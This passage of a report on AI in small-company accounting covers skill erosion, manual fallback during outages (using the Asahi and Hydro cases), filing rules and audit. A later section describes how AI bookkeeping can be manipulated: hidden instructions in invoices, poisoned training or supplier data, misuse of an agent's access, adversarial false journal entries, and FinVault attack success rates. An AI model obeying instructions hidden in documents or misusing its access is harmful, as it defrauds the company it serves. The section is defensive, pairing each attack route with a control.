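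How well staff keep their skills seems to depend largely on whether AI replaces practice or adds to it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice that the study associates with AI was linked to slower improvement among most users, but not among those connected with two elite student competitions. Because programmers can produce the same work with AI whether or not they have learned the skill, a test without AI is a practical way to find out who has learned it.

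### Junior accountants and auditors

Junior accountants who have always used AI may never learn the skills that experienced accountants can forget, a problem The Next Web calls "never-skilling". Bloomberg Government's *Accounting Education Must Foster AI Fluency Among Professionals* (2025) explains that juniors used to learn by processing invoices and reconciling accounts. These are among the first tasks that companies hand to AI, so Aldwick's next recruit may never have coded an invoice without it.

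Audit firms had a version of this problem before the current AI tools. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) cite research suggesting that software that tightly controlled each step of an audit held back auditors' learning early in their careers. Seethamraju and Hecimovic (2025) interviewed 14 people for *AI Use in Auditing*, most of them at large audit firms. Interviewees said the firms limited the skills problem by building AI for narrow tasks, leaving its use optional and training their staff. Seven of the 14 were audit partners, who have an interest in describing the risk as under control.

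The same paper warns of an illusion of competence, in which a tool makes a task so easy that users overrate their knowledge. It cites a 2014 study of novice auditors who felt they were better auditors because their software made the work easy. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of recruiters, however, some junior staff said they were afraid they could not do parts of their job without AI, although others had used it to learn.

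There may also be fewer juniors to train. Accountants Daily's *The silent cost of AI efficiency* cites a 2025 report from CPA Australia, an accountancy body, in which 19% of businesses in Asia-Pacific had cut back on hiring junior accountants because of AI. Fortune (2026) reported on a survey by BambooHR, a personnel software company, that found three senior hires for every entry-level one. Hiring experienced people suits each company now, but if most companies do it, there will be fewer experienced accountants to hire in ten years.

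With AI, juniors may learn other parts of the job sooner. Trainees told ICAEW that with less administrative work, they had more chances to learn about advisory work and attend client meetings. According to an opinion article in Accounting Today, firms can teach judgement separately from simple, repetitive tasks. Runyon (2026) recommends simulations for this purpose in *How accountants learn judgment in the age of AI*, published on the website of Thomson Reuters, which sells software to accountants.

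Esko Penttinen, one of the AccComp researchers, is more doubtful. He told Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI…*, that people need to work through the tedious details before they can have the "higher thoughts" that automation is supposed to free them for. Neither side can point to a trial on accountants. Good simulated cases might well teach more than months of processing stationery bills, but they would have to include the dull work of finding the right document.

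Until there is better evidence, Aldwick could have each new trainee code 15 invoices a day for six months before seeing the AI's answers. At eight minutes each, these would take two hours a day. The trainee would code about 1,900 invoices over the six months. Someone should choose them so that the trainee sees plenty of building work and credit notes.

### Which skills a company can let go

Some skills aren't worth keeping, such as adding up a column of figures by hand, which nobody at Aldwick needs to do. AccComp's accounting manager was glad that his staff understood fixed assets again, but he also said that profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was "the way to go". One of his accountants disliked that fixed assets now took up most of her time. Another objection to treating AccComp as a lesson in training is that the firm could have avoided the episode by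 keeping software that worked.

That option depends on the supplier, however. Customers of Bench and Botkeeper lost systems they had intended to keep. Even a company that keeps its system needs people who can tell whether the output is right. *Auditability as Human Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that AI lowers the value of routine procedure but can raise the value of judgement that an accountant can defend to an inspector or a court, because people still have to sign off the work.

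Aldwick could let a skill go if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

1. If the system stopped, could the company still finish its accounts on time without the skill, or hire someone who has it?
2. Can people check the system's output without it?
3. Can staff learn the skills the company needs to keep without learning this one first?

| Skill | Finish or hire in time? | Check without it? | Learn other skills without it? | Decision |
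|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keying in invoices at speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Let it go |
| Converting suppliers' product names from memory | Yes, with a written list | Yes | Yes | Let it go, but keep the list |
| Telling a repair from an improvement | No | No | No | All six practise |
| Reconciling suppliers' statements | No | No | No | All six practise |
| Calculating lease liabilities | Yes, an outside accountant could | No | Yes | Three people practise |
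| Estimating bills not yet received | No | No | Yes | Three people practise |

AccComp could hire consultants who knew how to do fixed-asset accounting, but its own accountants were responsible for reports they couldn't check.

The answers will change over time. Penttinen suggests that companies consider how likely a tool is to become unavailable, whether an external change could alter the skills they need, and whether their own managers might make a decision that puts the system at risk. A new lease standard or a planned change of ledger would be a good reason for Aldwick to go through the questions again.

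Aldwick should write down each step the system performs, and why, before it allows any staff skill to lapse. AccComp's accountants had forgotten that depreciation differences needed allocating at all, so they would not have thought to look up the method.

### A practice programme and its cost

Each of Aldwick's six accountants could do one six-hour manual exercise a quarter, in the middle of a month, after the close. That takes 144 hours a year, or about 1.3% of the team's 11,400 working hours. If the controller needs another ten hours a quarter to prepare and mark the exercises, the total is 184 hours. At an assumed £35 an hour, the programme costs £6,440 a year.

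Each accountant could spend the first two of the six hours coding 24 recent invoices without seeing the AI's answers, and the next two on a longer case that uses their assigned skills, such as a new lease or the year-end estimate of unbilled costs. They could then spend an hour and a half reconciling a supplier's statement that contains planted errors, and the last half hour correcting the manual. Aldwick needs some of this work anyway. If two people code each invoice separately, one session produces 72 invoices with checked answers, which the controller can use to refresh the AI's test set.

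The exercises have to be compulsory. While FAMSyst was working, AccComp encouraged most of its accountants to attend outside training but didn't require it, and busy accountants will always have a good excuse to skip a session. Joona Ruissalo, another of the AccComp researchers, suggests workshops on unusual cases and regular audits in which staff have to justify an output. Aldwick could combine the two by asking each accountant to explain one difficult entry to the others.

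The controller should mark each person's work separately. But a quarter's 24 invoices are too few to judge anyone by, since an accountant who is normally right 90% of the time could make anywhere from zero to five errors by chance. The year's total of 96 is a better guide, and the quarterly results are more useful for choosing what to practise next.

AccComp's accountants wrote their manuals after the software was gone. Manuals are easier to write while the system is working, because the author can compare the instructions with the system's output. The best test of a manual is to give it to a colleague who doesn't normally do the task and see where they get stuck.

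Aldwick should have at least two people who are good at each skill it keeps. If each expert has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, and they leave for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing both that year is 1%. But two experts may leave for the same reason, and the decision that drove away AccComp's key user could easily have driven away a second expert too. AccComp later changed how its teams worked, so that the knowledge came from the whole team and the leader helped only when nobody else could.

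The programme is easier to justify by the deadline than by the hours it saves. Suppose that practised accountants code an invoice in five minutes and unpractised ones take ten. The 2,900 invoices from a five-day outage would then take 242 hours with practice and 483 without it. The whole team can work about 45 hours a day, so clearing the backlog would take more than five days with practice and nearly eleven without it. The programme takes 184 hours a year, and Aldwick would need a five-day outage about every 16 months to recover that time, which is unlikely. Practice should also help the accountants spot errors in the monthly sample, even if the system never stops.

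No study has established that six hours a quarter is the right amount, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues leave how to prevent skill erosion to later research. The exercises also cover separate tasks, so they can't replace a full rehearsal of a manual close. Aldwick could start with six hours and adjust after a year, spending less time on skills where scores hold steady and more on those where they fall.

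## Closing the books when the system is down

Asahi Group Holdings, the Japanese brewer, had to close its books without its usual systems after a cyberattack on 29 September 2025. The attacker used ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. Asahi Group Holdings' *Measures to Prevent Recurrence of System Disruption by a Cyberattack* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to about 7am. By about 11am the company had disconnected its network and isolated its data centre, shutting down every system there. It also suspended its backup system to protect the copies. By then the attacker had been in the network for about ten days.

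### Two companies that published late

Asahi staff went back to taking orders by pen, paper and fax, according to the BBC's *How hackers forced brewing giant Asahi back to pen and paper*. Electronic ordering resumed in the first days of December. Over the last three months of 2025, revenue at Asahi's three main Japanese businesses ranged from about 70% to 90% of the previous year's.

The accounts took much longer to recover. In its *Notice Regarding Postponement of Disclosure of Financial Results for the Third Quarter* (2025), published two weeks after the attack, Asahi Group Holdings said it was prioritizing supply to customers and had lost access to accounting data. The attack affected only the last two days of the nine-month period ending 30 September, so almost all the records already existed, but the accountants could not reach them.

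Asahi published the figures it considered reliable while it worked on the full accounts. Asahi Group Holdings' *Business Progress Update in View of Delayed FY2025 Q3 Results Announcement* (2025) gave nine-month revenue for Europe, down 3.0%, and for Asia Pacific, up 3.1%, because those regions used separate systems. It gave no nine-month total for Japan. When the delayed accounts appeared on 10 March 2026, Just Drinks (2026) reported the same percentages for both regions, so the early figures had been safe to publish. Asahi had also published a similar update for the full year in February.

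Shareholders held their annual meeting on 24 March without any accounts. Asahi Group Holdings' *第102回 定時株主総会招集ご通知* (2026), the notice of the meeting, promised an extraordinary meeting once the accounts were ready. The company published its full-year results on 8 July and filed its annual securities report, which Japanese law requires, on 27 July. On 12 August it filed a correction, Asahi Group Holdings' *有価証券報告書の訂正報告書* (2026), to attach the business report, consolidated accounts and audit report it had omitted.

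Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, had a similar but shorter delay after a cyberattack in March 2019. It moved its first-quarter report from 30 April to 5 June because it lacked some of the systems and data it needed (Hydro, 2019). On the original date it published production volumes and market information instead. Hydro's *Operational and market update, first quarter 2019* (2019) estimated the cost of the attack in that quarter at 400m to 450m Norwegian kroner. Reuters (2019) reported that the company had struggled to restore its reporting, billing and invoicing systems.

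| Report | Original date | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asahi, third quarter of 2025 | 12 November 2025 | 10 March 2026 | 118 days |
| Asahi, full-year results for 2025 | 10 February 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 148 days |
| Asahi, annual securities report | 31 March 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 118 days |
| Hydro, first quarter of 2019 | 30 April 2019 | 5 June 2019 | 36 days |

Neither case was an AI failure, and an outage at Aldwick's AI vendor would probably do less harm. The accountants could still open the ledger, and nobody would have to search the network for an intruder. The useful comparison is the work that remained after the business was running again. Asahi restored electronic ordering in December but needed seven more months to publish its annual results. It attributes the delay to recovering and verifying data and working under alternative processes. Somebody eventually has to enter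 each paper record into the accounts, and Aldwick would have to do the same with every invoice it coded in a spreadsheet.

Asahi also had to postpone its results for the first quarter of 2026. The attack exposed a fault in the company's controls. In Asahi Group Holdings' *Notice Regarding a Material Weakness in Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2026), management concluded that its internal control was not effective because part of the Japanese business had not followed the company's rules on access rights. Jiji Press' *Asahi Group's Net Profit Falls 36.7 Pct in 2025* (2026) put the cost of the system failure at nearly 40bn yen and reported that four executives would return a fifth of their pay for three months.

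### When to switch, and which data to trust

A fallback is the prepared way of producing the accounts when a company cannot use or trust its usual system. Aldwick's plan should begin by naming the person who can decide to switch to the fallback. The financial controller is the obvious choice because they own the system, and a deputy needs the same authority in case the controller is on holiday. Without a named person, the accountants will probably keep waiting for the vendor to deliver a fix it says is an hour away.

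The plan also needs to set the longest outage Aldwick can tolerate before it switches to manual work. British financial regulators make banks set a similar limit, called an impact tolerance, for their important services. Aldwick's limit depends on the date. In the middle of a month, the company could wait two or three days. During the five-day close, the smallest manual job worth doing takes 150 hours, as the next part of the plan shows. The team has about 42 hours a day for it, so the job would take just over three and a half days. The controller therefore has to decide by the end of the first day, because a day later only 126 of the team's hours would remain.

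Switching too early is better than switching too late. If the system comes back a day after the controller declares a fallback, Aldwick has wasted about 42 hours of work, which costs £1,470 at the £35 an hour assumed for the practice programme. If the controller waits and the system stays down, Aldwick misses its deadline.

Next, the accountants need data to start from. In an ordinary outage they can use the live ledger, but after an attack they need the last copy that somebody has checked, which may not be the latest. Asahi restored its systems only from backups it had confirmed were safe. An intruder had been in its network for ten days, so the newest copies were the most suspect.

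The older the copy of the ledger, the more work the accountants must repeat. If it is a day old, they have to re-enter one day's invoices. If it is a week old, they have the same backlog as after a five-day outage, which would take even practised accountants more than a working week to clear. Aldwick should therefore copy the ledger every day and keep several weeks of copies. An accountant can check a copy by comparing its bank balance with the bank statement and its totals with the last month the controller signed off.

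### The minimum accounts, the templates and the logins

For the monthly close, Aldwick could manage with its bank balance, sales, payroll, stock, tax, and the amounts it owes and is owed. The directors could use those figures to check whether the company can pay its bills, and the bank could use them to check whether Aldwick is meeting its loan conditions. The analysis by department and the commentary on repair costs can wait. The published annual accounts have to be complete, but Aldwick has months to finish them.

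The accountants also need a template they can use without the platform. A spreadsheet will do, with a row for each invoice and columns for the supplier, invoice number, date, amount, VAT, account code, who coded it and who reviewed it. The invoice number matters most because it is the easiest way to find duplicates. Staff also need current lists of account codes, approved suppliers and open purchase orders, stored with the template somewhere they can reach without the usual login.

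Aldwick must still be able to receive new bills during an outage. In the first days after the attack, Asahi could not receive email from outside the company, according to The Star's *Asahi ships orders manually after cyberattack* (2025). Aldwick should set up a second email address with a different provider and give it to its largest suppliers before an outage happens.

Emergency logins to the ledger and the bank must work when the main login service is down. The plan should still keep setting up suppliers separate from paying them, even if giving all six accountants full access for the week would be faster. It should also freeze changes to suppliers' bank details, because a fraudster who hears about the outage may send a new account number, hoping nobody can check it. Each emergency login should expire after a week unless the controller renews it.

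### Coding a month of invoices in a week

Suppose an attack on 1 April destroys March's entries, and Aldwick's last trusted copy of the ledger dates from 28 February because nobody set up the daily copies. The company can reload sales and payroll from the systems that produced them, but the accountants must code all 12,000 March invoices again from the archived originals.

Coding 12,000 invoices at 12 an hour takes 1,000 hours. The six accountants have about 225 working hours in the five-day close, and if phone calls and meetings take 15, they have about 210 left. They can't code everything, so they should start with the largest invoices.

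If the 1,800 largest invoices carry 85% of the month's £24m, they are worth £20.4m and take 150 hours to code. The other 10,200 would then be worth £3.6m, or about £353 each, and Aldwick can estimate them as a single total. If that estimate is 10% out, the error is £0.36m, less than a fifth of the £2m materiality figure. The estimate would have to be about 56% out to cause a material error on its own.

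That leaves 60 hours. The accountants could spend 20 of them coding a random sample of 240 small invoices, then multiply the average amount by 10,200. If the standard deviation of the amounts is roughly equal to their average, as it usually is for such invoices, the estimated total should be within about 13% of the true figure 19 times out of 20. Assuming a 10% error is therefore realistic but not cautious. The accountants could also use the sample to divide the total between stationery, transport and so on.

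The other 40 hours should be spent reviewing the largest invoices. Tired people coding quickly will make mistakes, and if they put 5% of the £20.4m in the wrong accounts, the error is £1.02m, nearly three times the assumed error in the estimate. At five minutes per invoice, a second accountant could check the 480 largest in those 40 hours, including the roof invoice.

The plan is much weaker if two of the six accountants cannot code invoices. The other four have 140 hours, which is enough to code 1,680 invoices but leaves no time to review them. The two who cannot code invoices could reconcile the bank account and ask suppliers for statements, but they would also be the only people with time to check the coding.

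The four would do better to code fewer invoices and keep some time for review. If they code only the largest 1,320, they have 30 hours left, enough to check 360. The table assumes that the smallest 120 of the original 1,800 average £2,200 each and the smallest 480 average £3,000.

| | Six can code | Four can code as many as possible | Four stop early to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours available for coding and review | 210 | 140 | 140 |
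| Invoices coded | 1,800 | 1,680 | 1,320 |
| Hours left | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Value estimated | £3.6m | £3.9m | £5.0m |
| Effect of a 10% error in the estimate | £0.36m | £0.39m | £0.50m |

Stopping early adds only about £0.11m to the likely error in the estimate, so the review is well worth it.

None of this covers work that suppliers have done but not yet billed. Aldwick already estimates that amount every month, but the estimate needs more care when the system is down because the usual supporting data may also be missing. The controller should also add sensitive suppliers to the first batch, whatever the amount, because a £900 payment to a director's relative could matter more to the auditor than a £20,000 delivery of cardboard.

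### Going back to the system

The most dangerous moment may be when the AI comes back online. Its queue will hold 12,000 uncoded March invoices, and it will post them all unless someone stops it. The ledger already contains 1,800 of them, so Aldwick would count £20.4m of costs twice. If the accountants also forget to remove the estimate, they would count another £3.6m twice.

A safer return would go in this order:

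1. The vendor explains what failed, and the controller runs the 400-invoice test set before the AI can post anything.
2. An accountant imports the manual spreadsheet and marks those invoices as posted.
3. The AI codes the same 1,800 invoices as drafts, and staff investigate the differences. Some will be the AI's errors and some will be theirs.
4. The AI codes the other 10,200. An accountant checks a random 300, which takes 25 hours, and the controller removes the estimate on the day the real entries go in.
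5. Staff reconcile the largest suppliers' statements with the ledger to find anything missing or duplicated.
6. The controller cancels the emergency logins.

The third step gives Aldwick a set of large invoices that people coded without seeing the AI's answers. Producing such a set at any other time takes a lot of work.

If the small invoices turn out to be worth £3.9m, the estimate was £0.3m too low. In an ordinary month, Aldwick could put the difference in the next month's accounts. At the year end, it should correct the annual accounts before the directors approve them.

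If the AI does not return, the remaining 10,200 invoices would take 850 hours. Six accountants who can each spare ten hours a week would need 14 weeks and finish in mid-July. New invoices would keep arriving at 570 a day, more than the team could code even if it did nothing else. A manual fallback can therefore get Aldwick through one close, but a longer outage requires outside help or another system.

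### Comparing the alternatives

Aldwick could also fall back on an older system that follows fixed rules, a second AI supplier or an outsourced team. All the figures below except the cost of the practice programme are assumptions, and real quotes could differ widely.

| Fallback | Cost | Delay before it helps | What could stop it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | £6,440 a year for practice | A few hours | Loss of the ledger, the originals or key staff |
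| Older rule-based system | About £5,000 a year for hosting and upkeep | About a day | Loss of the ledger, supplier list or purchase orders |
| Second AI supplier | About £24,000 a year for a licence and upkeep | A day if already set up, weeks if not | The same model, cloud company or login service |
| Outsourced team | About £6,000 a year to reserve, plus £34,000 for the 10,200 small invoices | One or two weeks | Other customers who need help in the same week |

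The £34,000 estimate for the outsourced team is based on £40 an hour and the same speed as Aldwick's own accountants. A team that doesn't know Aldwick's suppliers might code six invoices an hour at first, which would double the bill. Such a team is more useful for clearing a backlog in May than for getting the close done on time in April.

Fixed rules suit small, regular bills. If they matched 60% of the small invoices by both number and value, Aldwick would have only about £1.4m left to estimate. The rules also keep working when a language model is unavailable. But somebody would have to update them for changes such as the new lease standard.

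For Aldwick, the best combination is probably to code large invoices by hand and small ones with simple rules. A second AI supplier would cost more than both together and may go down at the same time as the first, as in the earlier arithmetic on shared failures.

Asahi's overseas businesses show the value of keeping systems separate. The attack affected only systems managed in Japan. The company's Australian subsidiary published its own annual accounts on 28 April 2026, more than two months before the group did (Asahi Group Holdings, *Notice Regarding Financial Results of Consolidated Subsidiaries*, 2026).

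### Exporting data and leaving a supplier

Every fallback needs data that Aldwick can open without its software supplier. A useful export contains the original invoices, the ledger entries, the supplier list and the open purchase orders. It should also contain the history of each entry, including which version of the AI coded it and who changed it afterwards. Many platforms export a spreadsheet with links to the invoices, and those links stop working when the platform closes, so Aldwick needs the invoice files themselves.

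Someone should test the export as well as download it. An accountant can check that it contains 12,000 invoices worth £24m, then open 20 at random and match them to their ledger entries. This takes an hour or two a month.

The contract should let Aldwick export everything at any time, in a common format and without a fee. It should also require the supplier to give notice before closing the service or changing a major component, to keep read-only access open for perhaps 90 days after the contract ends, and to help with the move at an agreed price. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers who leave a cloud service at least 30 days to retrieve their data. British customers don't automatically get that right, but they could ask for the same minimum.

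Contract terms offer little protection when a supplier runs out of money. The supplier may have no staff left to respond, and the customer has to queue with other creditors to claim damages. Some customers pay a third party to hold a copy of the supplier's software, an arrangement called escrow. But if an AI product calls another company's language model, the copy will not run unless the customer also has access to that model. Regular exports are cheaper and more dependable, but they have to start before there is any sign of trouble, because some vendors have closed without warning.

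### Rehearsing the manual close

Asahi had a continuity plan before the attack and used it to set up its emergency headquarters. Two months later, the company announced in *Investigation Results and Future Measures on Cyberattack Data Exposure* (2025) that it would redesign its continuity plans and backups. Its later measures include regular recovery drills, which can expose weaknesses in a plan that looks complete, such as reliance on a password that only one person knows.

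Aldwick could start with a two-hour discussion in which the controller describes a failure and each accountant explains what they would do and which files they would open. In the next rehearsal, staff should restore a copy of the ledger on a computer with no connection to the usual platform. Many plans fail at this step because the copy is incomplete or the only licence key is on the system that is down.

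After that, Aldwick should work a full day without the AI in the middle of a month. The team has 42 hours for coding, enough for about 504 of the day's 570 invoices. If it finishes only 300, it is coding about seven an hour, and the 1,800 largest invoices would take 252 hours at the year end instead of 150. The plan fails below about 8.6 an hour, because coding alone would take more than the 210 hours. It's better to discover in October that the team is too slow, when the company can still train people or reduce the number of invoices it plans to code.

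The estimate is even easier to rehearse. Each month, the controller can estimate the total of the small invoices before looking at the ledger, then compare it with the AI's figure. Each rehearsal would take a few minutes, and after a year Aldwick would have 12 results to replace the assumed 10% error.

One rehearsal should leave out the most experienced accountant, and another should leave out the login service. A full-day rehearsal takes up the time of six busy people and costs £1,470. That is a reasonable price for finding out whether Aldwick could close its books, but there is little point in repeating it every month.

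### The EU's rules for financial firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies in the EU to do much of this planning. It has applied since January 2025 and covers technology that firms buy as well as technology they run themselves. Very small firms have lighter duties. DORA does not apply to Aldwick, but it is a useful model because it is more specific than most guidance.

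A firm must set a target recovery time and a limit on lost data for each function, and test its continuity plans at least once a year. If it restores backups on its own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the ones the data came from. After a recovery, the firm must check its data, and the act specifically mentions reconciliations. The firm must also report major incidents to the regulator.

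DORA also requires supplier contracts to provide for the return of data in an accessible format if the supplier closes or becomes insolvent. For a service that supports a "critical or important" function, the firm also needs a tested exit plan and a contractual transition period. Firms must consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier, although the act doesn't forbid such dependence. In November 2025 European supervisors named 19 technology suppliers as critical and brought them under direct oversight.

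Such functions include those whose failure would seriously damage a firm's finances or its compliance with financial services law. An AI system that produces a bank's reports to its supervisor would seem to support one, while a tool that drafts commentary for managers probably would not. DORA protects the continuity of financial services, but the deadlines for publishing accounts come from other laws.

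### Late accounts and incident disclosure

In the United States, a listed company that cannot file a report on time can submit a notice on Form 12b-25 no later than one business day after the deadline, and must explain why it could not file without unreasonable effort or expense. It then has 15 more calendar days for an annual report, or five for a quarterly one. A company that misses the extended deadline loses access for about a year to a short form that speeds up selling new shares. Its stock exchange can also begin a process that may end in delisting, though exchanges usually allow some months to catch up first.

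Japan decides each extension request separately. Asahi Group Holdings' *Notice Regarding Submission of Application for Approval to Extend the Deadline* (2026) shows that the company applied to its local finance bureau a week before its annual report was due and asked for almost four months. The bureau agreed by the next day. Asahi's report would have missed the extended deadline under the American rule by 103 days. JPX's *Extensions for Submission of Annual Securities Reports*, a list kept by the group that runs the Tokyo exchange, shows that approvals continued in November 2026. One company received an extension to the end of January on the day its half-year report was due.

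The Japanese approach suits a company that genuinely needs a long time to recover, but it leaves investors waiting with very little information. The American limit pressures companies to finish, and perhaps to sign accounts they have not checked properly. Partial figures like Asahi's reduce the problem under either system.

Aldwick has more time. A private British company must file its accounts within nine months of its year end, so Aldwick's deadline is 31 December. It can ask Companies House, the official register, for an extension if it applies before the deadline and has a good reason. Late filing brings an automatic penalty of £150 to £1,500 for a private company, doubled if it was also late the year before, and the directors may face prosecution. Aldwick could therefore miss its five-day close without breaking the law, and in some outages a late close would be better than a bad one.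 Its bank may allow less time, because loan agreements often require regular accounts by a fixed date.

A listed company must separately report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, under a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023. Banking associations petitioned the SEC in 2025 to withdraw the rule, so companies should check its current status. An attack on a supplier can count, because the rule covers systems that a company uses as well as those it owns. The rule would not normally apply if an AI vendor goes bankrupt or a faulty update stops its service, because an incident has to involve something unauthorised, but the company would still have to explain any late financial report.

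If an attack exposes personal data, the company also has deadlines for reporting it. Asahi sent Japan's privacy regulator a preliminary report the day after the attack and a final one on 26 November. In Britain, Aldwick would have 72 hours from discovering a breach to notify the data protection regulator, unless the breach was unlikely to put people at risk. That deadline could fall during the close, so someone outside the accounting team should handle the notification.

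### When the auditor cannot get the records

An auditor who cannot obtain the usual records first looks for other evidence. If Aldwick had lost the roofer's invoice, the auditor could ask the roofer for a copy, find the £60,000 payment in a later bank statement and visit the warehouse to see the roof. Evidence from outside the company is often more reliable than the company's own record, but it takes longer to collect, which is one reason accounts can stay late after the systems are running again.

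Aldwick's £3.6m estimate should cause little trouble if the original invoices survive. The auditor will arrive weeks later, after the AI or the accountants have coded the invoices, and can compare the estimate with the real total. The auditor will also treat the controls used in the manual period as separate from the AI's. Tests of the AI's approval limits in January don't show whether a spreadsheet was reliable in April, so Aldwick has to keep the spreadsheet, the reviewers' notes and the record of who used the emergency logins.

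If the evidence is gone and nothing can replace it, the auditor has to change the opinion. Under international standards, which Britain follows with some additions, the auditor gives a qualified opinion when the possible errors are material but confined to part of the accounts. In it, the auditor states that the accounts give a true and fair view except for the possible effects of the missing evidence. Aldwick could receive a qualified opinion if it lost all support for £3.6m of costs, because that amount is above its materiality figure. When the possible errors are both material and pervasive, the auditor gives no opinion, which is called a disclaimer. That would be likely if Aldwick lost a whole year's purchase records. British auditors must also report if a company has failed to keep adequate accounting records.

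A private company can file accounts with a qualified opinion, though its bank will want an explanation. The SEC generally does not accept an annual report if missing evidence has led the auditor to qualify or disclaim the opinion. A listed American company in that position has to rebuild its records or find other evidence, and its report remains overdue until it does.

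## Correcting the accounts when the system was manipulated or wrong unnoticed

A system that keeps running with wrong figures can do more harm than one that stops, because the directors, the bank and the tax authority act on the accounts before anyone knows that they need correcting. Britain's Post Office, for example, used faulty data from Horizon, a non-AI system supplied by Fujitsu, to wrongfully prosecute people who ran its branches. If Horizon had stopped working instead, it could not have supplied this false evidence. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs could be unintentionally going easy on tech ‘parasite’*, compensation alone will cost £1.8bn.

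### How £450,000 a month becomes material

Suppose that after an update in November, Aldwick's AI starts to record £450,000 of repairs a month as improvements to buildings. Each month's total comes from 90 invoices of about £5,000, all below the £10,000 threshold at which an accountant must approve building work. After four months the misrecorded repairs total £1.8m, which is below the £2m materiality figure. They reach £2.25m in March, the last month of Aldwick's financial year.

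The usual checks could all miss this. A random sample of 600 invoices should contain four or five of the 90, but the reviewer may accept the AI's reason for each. The monthly accuracy test would find no problem if all the building invoices in the test set were for larger jobs. The bank reconciliation would still agree, because Aldwick did pay the builders.

A much cruder comparison would catch the fault. If the AI normally records 10 small building jobs a month as improvements, the fault raises the number to 100. An accountant who checked the number of entries in each account, as well as their total value, would see the jump in the first month.

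Errors can also build up over several years. At £100,000 a month, the AI would overstate profit by £1.2m a year, which is below materiality, but after two years the balance sheet would include £2.4m of improvements that nobody made. Since 2006 the SEC's staff have told American companies to measure an error by both its effect on the year's profit and the total it leaves in the balance sheet. Aldwick would be wise to do the same.

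### Where manipulation can enter

Hidden instructions in an invoice are dangerous because a language model receives its user's instructions and the document it is processing as the same kind of text. Developers can label the two, but the model may still follow instructions in the document. Someone could therefore manipulate the model by sending an invoice, without having access to Aldwick's systems.

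Corrupted data takes effect more slowly and is harder to trace. Anyone who can change a classifier's training examples, or the staff corrections it learns from, can influence how it codes later invoices. Reference data is a simpler target. If a fraudster gets a false supplier onto the approved list, an AI that is working correctly will match that supplier's invoices to the list.

An AI agent also has access rights that somebody else could misuse. If the agent can add suppliers, post entries and prepare payments, anyone who can direct it can do the same, even a clerk whose own login permits none of these actions. The ledger may attribute them only to the agent.

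Before language models came into accounting, Schreyer, Reimer and colleagues (2019) studied a related threat in *Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting*. They trained a neural network on a year of one organisation's journal entries, more than 300,000 lines, to generate false entries resembling the real ones. They wanted to mislead the software that auditors use to pick out unusual entries. In one illustration, the network replaced a $47,632.45 invoice, which exceeded a $25,000 approval limit, with five smaller entries that added up to the same amount. In another, it surrounded a payment to a seldom-used account with similar false entries so that the payment no longer stood out.

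The paper shows that a false entry can look normal in every respect that audit software examines. To expose it, an auditor needs evidence from outside the ledger, such as a bank statement, because an invented payment has no matching withdrawal. The paper does not report how often audit software missed the false entries, and its method assumes an insider who can copy the ledger and add or replace entries in it.

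Newer tests attack the AI agent itself. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built 31 simulated workplaces, based on real regulatory cases, where agents could change database records. It ran 856 attacks against each of ten models and judged success by what happened in the simulated system, not by what the agent wrote. On average, attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time against Qwen3-Max, the least resistant model, and 6.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5, the most resistant.

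Although attacks on Haiku succeeded only 6.7% of the time on average, at least one of the eight techniques worked on 26% of the 107 vulnerabilities targeted. If every attack had an independent 6.7% chance of success, that figure would be about 43%. The successes were therefore concentrated in fewer places, which is encouraging for a company that can find and close them, though a fraudster needs only one. The test covered work such as lending, insurance and payments rather than bookkeeping, and developers have since replaced several of the models, so the percentages are not an estimate of Aldwick's risk.

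Both studies are laboratory work, and in the best-known confirmed thefts criminals deceived people, not accounting AI. Between 2013 and 2015, a Lithuanian man used a company with the same name as a Taiwanese hardware manufacturer to send false invoices to Google and Facebook, which paid more than $100m. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup confirmed that it had been defrauded in Hong Kong, where an employee sent about £20m to criminals after a video call with AI-generated likenesses of colleagues. An AI system that processes invoices will receive the same kind of false documents.

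### Matching controls to the routes

Most of the controls that limit these attacks are older than AI, and they still work when the AI fails to detect the attack.

| Route | Control | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a document | The AI that processes invoices cannot create suppliers or release payments | It could still put a cost in the wrong account |
| Corrupted supplier list | One person adds a supplier, another approves payment, and someone confirms new bank details independently | The two people could collude |
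| Corrupted training data | Named staff approve changes, and the controller keeps a separate copy | The approver could accept a wrong answer |
| Misuse of an agent's access | The agent has its own restricted login and a limit on payments | Losses below the limit |
| False entries that look normal | Staff reconcile the ledger to bank and supplier statements obtained directly | A supplier could send a false statement |

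Independent confirmation means phoning the supplier on a number Aldwick already held, not the one in the email requesting the change. British banks also check whether the name on a payment matches the name on the account, but that check might not have stopped the fraud against Google and Facebook, because the fraudster's company had the same name as the supplier. If 20 suppliers change their details each month and each call takes 15 minutes, the calls take five hours a month.

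A limit on each payment isn't enough, as the split invoice in Schreyer and colleagues' example suggests. An agent that can pay £5,000 at a time without approval can pay £50,000 in ten payments. Aldwick should also limit the weekly total for each supplier and for all suppliers combined. Letting the agent prepare payments but never release them would be safer still.

These controls protect the company's money better than the accuracy of its accounts. None of them would catch the £450,000 of repairs, because genuine builders did the work and received the right amount.

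### Birmingham's unreliable books

Birmingham City Council had unreliable books for years, with no known attacker and no AI involved. In April 2022 the council replaced its SAP accounting system with Oracle Fusion, a cloud product for accounts, payroll and personnel. Jacobs reports in *Birmingham faces IT catastrophe as Oracle project costs balloon* that the council customised the product, which it had meant to use as sold. The changes included a custom bank reconciliation tool, which failed at launch.

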